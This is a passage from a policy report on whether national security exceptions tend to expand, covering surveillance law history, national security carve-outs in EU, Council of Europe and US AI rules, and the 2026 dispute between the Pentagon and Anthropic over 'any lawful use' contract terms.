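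History gives some support to the view that exceptions do not always expand. During the Second World War, the US government interned more than 120,000 Japanese Americans. *War Stories* (2006), in The American Interest, argued that measures after 2001 had been mild for civil liberties at home by comparison. If each crisis began where the last one ended, the government would have started from mass internment in 2001, and it did not. Other countries have sometimes retreated too. A 2010 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber pointed to an Australian bill that would remove some of the most criticised parts of a 2005 anti-terrorism law. The post presented the ratchet as confined to the United States, but the French and British records since then make that hard to maintain.

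The objection is weaker for secret surveillance. Legislators can withdraw a power only if they know how officials are using it. When Posner and Vermeule published their article, the President's Surveillance Program had been running for two years, and only a few members of Congress knew about it. *War Stories* came out about a week after the FISA Court secretly ordered phone companies to hand over their call records. Nobody could have hidden the internment of 120,000 people, but the government hid the phone programme for seven years. Secrecy therefore provides much of the missing mechanism for surveillance, because it lets a power grow without a vote and prevents a vote that might reverse it.

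The History News Network blog post *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* suggests another mechanism, which works even in public. Emergencies create institutions and a generation of well-connected officials who believe in them. In the United States, such people shaped foreign and defence policy for decades after the Second World War.

Posner and Vermeule's point about technology is sound, but it is not evidence against the expansion of exceptions. If better computers let an agency do more under the same wording, the exception has expanded, whether or not an emergency played a part. Much of the growth in the surveillance cases also came between attacks, through new interpretations and minor amendments, so Ackerman's attack-by-attack cycle describes it poorly. Technology, secrecy and stored data explain more of the growth than that cycle does.

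### When is growth a fair adaptation?

Defenders of wider powers can accept that exceptions grow and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue that the public may support more security, even with a moderate loss of civil liberties, because people have learned that attacks are more likely or more deadly than they had thought and have reasonably accepted a different balance. Vermeule (2008) agrees that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

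This argument holds only if circumstances have changed, the wider power addresses the change, and the people who approve it know what they are approving. France's scanning of web addresses meets the first condition, because communication has moved from the telephone network to the internet. The evidence for the second is weak, since Parliament's intelligence committee had found the results uneven. The third was largely met, since lawmakers debated the change openly, though they could not see the programs' classified details.

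Vermeule's test can be roughly applied to the American programmes by looking at what Congress did once it knew about them. Congress ended bulk collection of phone records, which suggests that the government had taken more than legislators would have granted. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the Patriot Act's main authors, called the programme an abuse of that law, although Givens cautions that he may have had political motives. Congress authorised warrantless interception of foreigners' messages on broader terms than Bush had claimed, which suggests the opposite. The House split 212 to 212 in 2024 on requiring warrants to search those messages for information about Americans, so the test is inconclusive on that question.

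The test is also flawed because legislators who vote after a disclosure still fear blame for the next attack, so they may approve more than a calm weighing of benefits and drawbacks would support. But the results suggest that informed lawmakers can tell programmes apart, whereas a strict ratchet theory would predict that they approve whatever they find.

### When powers shrank

Several powers shrank, at least for a time. Each case involved at least one of the following: public disclosure, a date when the power would expire unless renewed, or a court that ruled against it or found violations.

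| What shrank | Disclosure | End date or renewal | Court | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping at home, 1978 | Yes: Church Committee | No | Yes: the Keith ruling, for domestic threats | Bush bypassed the new law from 2001 |
| Bulk internet metadata, 2004 | No | Yes: Bush's order was expiring | No | The FISA Court allowed it again four months later |
| Bulk call records, 2015 | Yes: Snowden | Yes: Section 215 was expiring | Yes: Second Circuit | A narrower programme replaced it and lapsed in 2020 |
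| "About" collection, 2017 | Mainly to the court | Yes: yearly approval | Yes: FISA Court | Congress allowed a restart in 2018, then banned it in 2024 |
| FBI searches for Americans, 2022–2024 | Yes: court opinions | Yes: Section 702 was expiring in 2024 | Yes: FISA Court | Searches rose by a third in 2025 |
| French scanning of web addresses, 2025 | Already public | No | Yes: Constitutional Council | Parliament restored it with conditions in 2026 |
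| Section 702 itself, 2026 | Partly: press reports on filters | Yes: 12 June | Partly: the March ruling | Collection can continue until March 2027 |

Five of the seven contractions happened near an end date or a renewal. Opponents of a power normally need a majority to remove it, but when it is about to expire, its supporters need a majority to keep it. This helps opponents only if people know what they are renewing. Congress extended Section 215 repeatedly while the phone programme was secret, and Bush kept renewing his own orders for more than five years.

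A court was involved in at least five of the seven cases, but courts had also approved some of the same practices earlier. The FISA Court authorised bulk collection of phone records for nine years before the Second Circuit, which heard from the ACLU as well as the government, ruled against it. In the 2017 case the FISA Court heard from no outside opponent, but it had a specific rule and a record of violations. Judges seem to restrain agencies more when they have an opposing argument or a clear rule to enforce than when they have only a general word such as "relevant" and the government's account of it.

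The 2004 episode fits the pattern least well because the pressure came from officials inside the Justice Department and not from the public or a judge.

The fall in FBI searches mostly reflects less use of the exception, although the 2024 ban on searches made solely to find evidence of a crime narrowed it slightly.

Section 702 expired partly by political accident. On 5 June 2026, Republicans who wanted changes to the surveillance power joined the opposition on a Senate procedural vote (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). Six days later the House left for a recess without passing a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). But a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting Director of National Intelligence had also threatened the extension (CBS News, *House to take up last-minute extension of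 key FISA spy power*, 2026), and Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill.

The lapse is still evidence that such powers can expire, even when the government considers them important. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (McDaniel, 2026, NPR). Congress let it lapse anyway, though lawmakers may have found that easier because collection did not have to stop at once.

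Expansion was generally faster than contraction. The FISA Court approved the phone programme within days of the application, but ending it took nine years and required a leak, a lawsuit and an act of Congress. Most contractions also left part of the power in place or were short-lived.

### The cases nobody can count

Almost all of this evidence comes from programmes that somebody exposed, investigated or took to court. Journalists and inquiries look for scandals, so they rarely report on an exception that stayed within its limits for forty years, which makes expansion look more common than it is. Secret expansions that never leaked are also missing, which biases the evidence the other way.

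The public also does not always see exceptions shrink. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk after deciding that it had limited value, before the public knew that the collection existed. Agencies may have dropped other programmes without anyone outside noticing.

Known cases are a poor guide to how often exceptions expand, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 exceptions expand, and outsiders learn of half of those and one in twenty of the rest. They then know of 10 that expanded and 4 that did not. Now suppose 60 of the 100 expand, and outsiders learn of one in six of those and one in ten of the rest. They again know of 10 that expanded and 4 that did not. In both cases 71% of the known exceptions expanded, but the true share is 20% in the first and 60% in the second.

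A better test would list every security exception in a set of laws when each was adopted and follow them all for the same number of years. Of the works discussed here, Naarttijärvi's study of Swedish legislative papers comes closest, because it starts from a country's lawmaking rather than its scandals. It found repeated expansion, though secret interpretations of the laws would not appear in those papers.

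Expansions are hard to count even when an exception's text is public. FISA's wartime exception has been limited to fifteen days since 1978, so a survey of statutes would record no growth. It would miss the largest expansion of the period, which came in 2001, when the president claimed a separate power to bypass the act.

### What "tend to" can fairly mean

The evidence suggests that a national security exception is likely to grow if its users interpret it in secret, its main terms can be stretched, the data it produces stays available for new uses, and nothing forces a fresh decision by people who know how it works. The phone records programme had the first three features, and although judges renewed it frequently, they heard only from the government. The evidence does not show that most exceptions expand, because nobody knows how many exist or what has happened to them.

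Here "tend to" describes a pressure that other forces can overcome, as several did. The claim would be weaker if researchers found many exceptions with these features that had kept the same reach for decades. It would be stronger if a full survey found that exceptions with narrow terms and informed reviewers who heard opposing arguments had mostly stayed within their limits.

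## What exceptions do current AI rules contain?

Most current AI rules exclude national security. The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI used only for national security, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty does not require governments to apply it to their national security work. In the United States, the White House's rules for federal agencies do not cover national security systems, for which President Biden issued separate rules in 2024. Police in the EU have a narrower exception that lets them use live facial recognition only for listed purposes, normally after a judge or independent authority has approved it.

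### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and policing. Article 2(3) exempts national security work from all of these rules, including the bans. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the wording.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of organisation they entrust with the work. It excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU, if people there use the output only for those purposes. For example, a European intelligence service could read a foreign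 partner's AI-written reports without bringing the partner's system under the Act.

This is a scope exclusion, with no duty to keep records or report, and it covers contractors as well as government agencies.

### What the word "exclusively" limits

Many AI tools have several uses, so the word "exclusively" seems to make the exclusion narrow. Under Recital 24, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the Act, a company that sells a system for both security and police work must comply with the Act. If an agency uses a security system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, the Act covers that use, and the agency must make sure the system complies.

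Under the recital, an intelligence service can take a product made for civilians or the police, modify it or not, and use it outside the Act as long as that particular use is for national security. The word "exclusively" therefore restricts companies and agencies that borrow security tools more than it restricts the intelligence services.

The rule on borrowed tools directly guards against function creep. FISA had no equivalent when the FBI began searching foreign intelligence data for evidence of ordinary crimes. But the recital covers how a system is used and does not mention what happens to its results.

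### How the Commission interprets it

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) sets out how the European Commission interprets the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In the Commission's view, the exclusion depends on what the AI is used for, not on who uses it. The Act does not apply when a private firm scans faces to gather intelligence for a national agency. It does apply when police use AI to prevent or investigate crime, even to guard against threats to public security. It also covers EU bodies such as Europol, the police agency, and Frontex, the border agency. The Commission adopts the Court's 2020 definition of national security and notes that this definition does not cover road safety or the administration of justice.

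A terrorist threat could fall under either the AI Act's national security exclusion or its rules for police. The Court's definition of national security includes terrorism, but the Act also lets police use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou examines the difficulty of separating national security from public security. EU law defines the two in much the same way. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them partly by how serious a threat is and partly by time, since a threat to national security must be present or foreseeable, while risks to public security are general and permanent. A company selling software cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customers will face. National security agencies also increasingly work with the police, which makes the line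 harder to draw in practice.

### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 of the Act contains a conditional permission. It bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as cameras film them, and then allows three exceptions. Holistic AI's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a compliance company's copy of the amended text, lists them:

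- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and that law may be stricter than the Act. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and limit each use to a certain time, area and set of people. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for.

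A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, police must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify two regulators of every use. The regulators report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes annual figures. Neither the notifications nor the annual reports may include sensitive operational details.

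The EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification does not cover searches of recorded footage (*AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). Police could not avoid the ban by slightly delaying a live feed, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

Nobody has yet tested these conditions through enforcement. The ban took effect in February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August of that year. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement action over any of the Act's banned practices.

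The EU amended the Act in 2026. The amending text, published in May, added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Council of the EU, 2026). It did not change the security exclusion or the purposes for which police may use live facial recognition, but it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those for police, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

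### One face-matching tool, several sets of rules

If the police and the intelligence service in one EU country both want to buy the same face-matching tool, the rules depend on which of them is the customer and on the tool's purpose.

| What happens | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| The company sells the tool only to the intelligence service, for national security | Nothing |
| The company sells it to both | The company must meet the Act's requirements, with the high-risk rules due in December 2027 |
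| The service scans live station cameras to gather intelligence | Nothing, even if the company sells the same tool to the police |
| Police scan the same cameras for a murder suspect | A national law, prior approval and notification, as Article 5 sets out |
| Police search last week's recordings for the suspect | The high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| The service lends its own tool to the police for one night | The police must check before using it that the system complies |
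| The service spots the suspect during its own intelligence work and tells the police | Probably nothing for the search itself |

The last row is the weakest point. If the police asked the service to look for the suspect, then under the Commission's purpose test the search was probably police work and needed approval under Article 5. If the service came across the suspect while looking for spies, the search was probably outside the Act. Only the two agencies would know which had happened, because outsiders would see the same arrest either way. American law leaves a similar opening, since the NSA may pass on evidence of crime from Section 702 data.

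National intelligence law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law also covers the photographs if the service got them from a company or the police, because only purely governmental processing falls outside that law. But these laws do not contain the AI Act's specific requirements, such as its rules on testing accuracy.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

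The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3(2), a government does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether.

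Each government may choose to exclude national security activities from the scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption". The exclusion covers private companies as well as public bodies. It is also looser than the AI Act's exclusion, because an activity need only be "related to" national security and can serve other purposes too. A border system that looks for both terrorists and people who have overstayed their visas might qualify.

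Unlike the AI Act, the treaty excludes national security on the condition that governments' security work respects international human rights law and democratic institutions. This mostly restates duties they already have. The treaty's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security, so Vogiatzoglou finds the exclusion especially hard to justify. During the drafting, CINGO, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, also started from the European Convention in its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023).

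People can still take complaints about security AI against Council of Europe members to the European Court of Human Rights. The court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Israel or Japan, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists among the signatories. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

### The White House budget office's memos

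After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo in March 2024 telling federal agencies how to manage the risks of the AI they use. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps a similar structure. Before using "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test it and assess its effects. It must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal.

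Both memos exclude AI that works as part of a "national security system". A federal statute defines this as a system used for intelligence, military command, weapons, or making and breaking codes. The definition also covers systems that handle classified information under special procedures and systems that are critical to a military or intelligence mission, though routine business software such as payroll does not count as critical.

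Unlike the European one, this scope exclusion depends largely on the computer system that an AI tool belongs to. An agency might exempt a tool from the memo by running it inside a national security system, even if it used the tool for much the same work as before.

The memos also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the budget office. Waivers are available for any high-impact system, including those unrelated to security.

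Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* argued that Biden's order and the draft of the first memo exempted much of the work of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The department already used secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer checks and had paid researchers to develop "risk assessments" of social media accounts. These systems directly affect people in the United States, so the exemption reached well beyond spying abroad.

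### Biden's rules for security agencies

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for the excluded systems. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and the White House published a companion framework for agencies to follow. These rules, which this report calls a separate security regime, ban some uses and require safeguards for others.

The banned uses include tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, and inferring someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies may not remove human control from actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. They also may not use AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech, though this ban adds little because it covers only suppression that is already unlawful.

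The high-impact uses include identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action. Agencies must assess the risks of these uses, test the systems and keep people in charge. A chief AI officer can waive these requirements, as one can under the budget office's memos. In the face-matching example, an American intelligence agency would follow this framework, and an FBI team using an ordinary computer system would follow M-25-21. Neither document governs a city police department.

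President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and told officials to review everything done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. That instruction did not by itself cancel the memorandum that Biden's order had called for. Since then, the memorandum's force has depended on the review and on any later presidential orders, which can be classified. Congress did not write these rules, so a president can change or withdraw them without a vote.

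### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. They check, among other things, that operators can limit where and for how long the weapon works, and that the plans for testing it are adequate.

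The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the separate legal review. The Defense Department wrote the rules, carries out the reviews and grants the waivers.

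### State laws

State AI laws mostly regulate companies, and states have little power over federal agencies, so the exceptions in these laws concern companies that supply the federal government. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer does not have to publish plans for managing harm that its model might help cause in a lawful military operation.

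The California law also lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full version for five years.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, exempted companies working under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless their AI helped make decisions about jobs or housing. The drafters kept the safeguards in those two areas because ordinary people were most likely to encounter a contractor's AI there.

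### How the exceptions compare

| Rule | Form of the exception | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Scope exclusion | "Exclusively", and the rule on other uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, on live facial recognition | Conditional permission | Listed purposes, prior approval, notification |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 3(2) | Optional scope exclusion | Existing human rights law |
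| M-25-21 | Scope exclusion, plus waivers | The statute's definition; written reasons for waivers |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Separate regime with waivers | Banned uses; safeguards for high-impact uses |
| Directive 3000.09 | Separate regime with exemptions and a waiver | Legal review, even after a waiver |
| California's SB 53 | Scope exclusion and conditional permission | "Lawful" activity; a record of removed text |

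The European texts that exclude security work are public and took years to negotiate, so a government would find them hard to rewrite quietly. Officials could still widen the exclusions by interpreting "national security" more broadly. In the United States, the main exceptions are in executive documents, which officials can reinterpret or replace.

### Should AI laws leave security work out?

The EU justifies the national security exclusion in Recital 24 of the AI Act by citing the treaty clause that leaves national security to the member states. Vogiatzoglou replies that the Act arguably conflicts with the EU Court's 2020 ruling on that clause, because the exclusion covers private companies as well as governments.

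One weakness of this reply is that the Court was interpreting the scope of an existing privacy law, and the EU's legislators may be free to give a new law a narrower scope. But if they had that choice, the treaty did not require them to exclude private suppliers, and they need another reason for doing so.

The recital justifies excluding military systems on the ground that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force than rules for products on the EU market. This is persuasive for missiles, but less clearly so for the many military tasks that do not involve force. When governments were negotiating the Act, ECNL (2022), a group that promotes civil society rights, asked whether the exclusion would extend to peacekeeping and conflict prevention, and whether it would cover products that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies. The final text excludes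 systems sold exclusively for military purposes, whoever makes them, which answers the second question.

Intelligence services also argue that they need secrecy, since a public register of their AI tools would help the people they are watching. Yet the rules on live facial recognition protect secrets without removing oversight. Police do not have to reveal sensitive operational details in their notifications, and they can get a judge's approval without telling the suspect. Lawmakers could have applied the same approach to intelligence work, though some safeguards would fit badly, since an agency can hardly consult the public about a secret system or offer an appeal to someone who must not know about the surveillance.

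The recital's last argument is that national security already has its own national rules. An article in Just Security objects that separate rules are likely to protect people less and that the public often cannot check them. It cites a 2017 inspection that faulted five Homeland Security trials of social media monitoring for not measuring whether they worked. It proposes that security agencies follow the same basic rules as the rest of government, with narrow, public changes where a specific security need justifies them.

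Outsiders have trouble judging how good the separate rules are. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) catalogued AI rules in places such as Brazil, Japan, Britain and the EU in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They left out autonomous weapons and military escalation. They found few bans aimed at the gravest dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, but caution that some relevant provisions may lie within national security and defence carve-outs.

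Their results also suggest that conditional permissions have a practical advantage. Of the 39 absolute bans they found, 27 specified no way to detect a breach, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Conditional bans usually belong to a regulatory system that already has a supervisor. The survey did not cover security agencies, so this is only indirect evidence that conditions would work for them.

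The EU AI Act's exclusion for national security may matter less in practice than its critics fear. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to develop AI purely for national security. Companies that also sell to other customers will have to comply with the Act, so intelligence services may end up buying compliant products. Those products would meet the Act's standards for accuracy and security. But the services would still not be bound by the Act's limits on whom they can search for or its requirement for a judge's approval, because those rules apply to the user, and the exclusion covers a service's own use.

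## Are AI exceptions already widening?

Security agencies gained more freedom to use AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly without changes to the wording of AI laws. The Pentagon began insisting that AI contracts allow any lawful use. A federal appeals court then interpreted a law about unsafe suppliers broadly enough to cover a company that refused these terms. Immigration officers in the United States and police in Hungary also gained new uses of facial recognition, though mainly under ordinary powers. Much of the evidence is missing because the Pentagon's contracts and uses of AI are largely secret.

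### A contract term for "any lawful use"

Most AI rules exclude national security, so a supplier's terms can be one of the few limits that apply specifically to military AI. AI companies usually have a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the Pentagon a looser policy than it gave other customers. The Pentagon's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human involvement.

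Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history of the dispute over those two bans. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

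On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, extended the demand to all of the department's contracts for AI services, instructing officials to add "any lawful use" language to each one. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

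Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

### Who should set the limits?

The government holds that law and policy already limit what the military can do, and that private companies should not add their own limits. The Constitution and FISA restrict surveillance of Americans, and a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed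 the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

Pentagon officials also gave practical reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might disable its software during a mission. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

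Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that AI changes what surveillance is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

If the Pentagon did not plan these uses, the two bans would have had little effect on it in the short run. But it is unclear exactly what they cover. A commander could reasonably worry about whether a missile defence system counts as autonomous warfare, and about who would decide that during an attack. Anthropic had a similar worry about "lawful", since the government would decide what the word meant.

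### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for banning a contractor, so they are national security exceptions to ordinary purchasing rules. Anthropic won in California on 27 August 2026 and lost in Washington on 25 September.

| Issue | District court, California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
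|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No: it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes: a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
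| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and ban on contractors' dealings struck down | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's systems |

Lin found that the Pentagon had no evidence for its fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a hidden way in, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The Pentagon's memo had also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but ruled that it could not use these penalties to punish criticism.

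The D.C. Circuit decided its case, No. 26-1049, under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, summarises the opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in training each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

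The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow. Under those definitions, a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a security risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that this turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors.

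Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean something deceptive and subversive. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

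Her reading fits the rest of the list better. The majority's strongest reply is that a military system that stops working does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. But the Pentagon could avoid that danger by buying a different model, without declaring the first supplier a threat.

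The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. They conflict on free speech, where the two courts looked at much the same events and disagreed about the government's motive.

Neither case is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the California judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since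 2018, so Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take this one.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal rested on principles that included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". These sound like the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

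The main difference was who would decide what the limits meant. Excerpts published by OpenAI show that its contract allowed all lawful purposes. The contract barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and required private information to be handled under existing surveillance law. If the Pentagon changed its policy on human control, that limit would change too. In early March 2026, OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. That is closer to a fixed limit, but the word "deliberately" leaves out people whose information an agency gathers while looking for someone else.

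In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business. Outsiders cannot check his claim because the full contract is not public.

Anthropic's own limit had a gap as well. In *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026), Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, quotes New York Times reporting that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. That material includes Americans' messages to foreign targets. The group argues that officials would not call this "mass surveillance" of Americans, because the targets are foreigners.

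### Why "lawful" is a moving limit

When a contract allows any lawful use, the permitted uses change whenever the law does or government lawyers reinterpret it, which they can do in secret. Changing a contract's list of forbidden uses requires both sides to agree.

Suppose a company had sold the NSA software for analysing phone calls in 2000, under a contract allowing any lawful use. The government would have counted bulk searches of Americans' call records as a permitted use from October 2001, when the president secretly ordered their collection, until Congress banned bulk collection in 2015. The contract would have stayed the same, and the company might have learned of the order and the ban from the newspapers.

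The government can fairly reply that this is how law works for everyone. Elected lawmakers should be able to change what the military does without asking its suppliers, and the legal limit can also tighten, as it did in 2015. A company's policy can change too, and Anthropic had already loosened its own. But this reply assumes that lawmakers make the changes. In the surveillance cases, officials and judges had often secretly expanded what the law allowed years before Congress voted on those changes.

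The Pentagon has even more room with autonomous weapons, because it can rewrite its own directive on them. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits.

The term may also spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has been working on a similar standard for AI purchases across the government.

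### Buying data without a warrant

The argument over surveillance was partly about data that anyone can buy. According to New York Times reporting that Restore the Fourth quotes, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

Many phone apps record their users' locations, and some share them with advertisers and data brokers, who sell them on. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday is easy to connect to a person.

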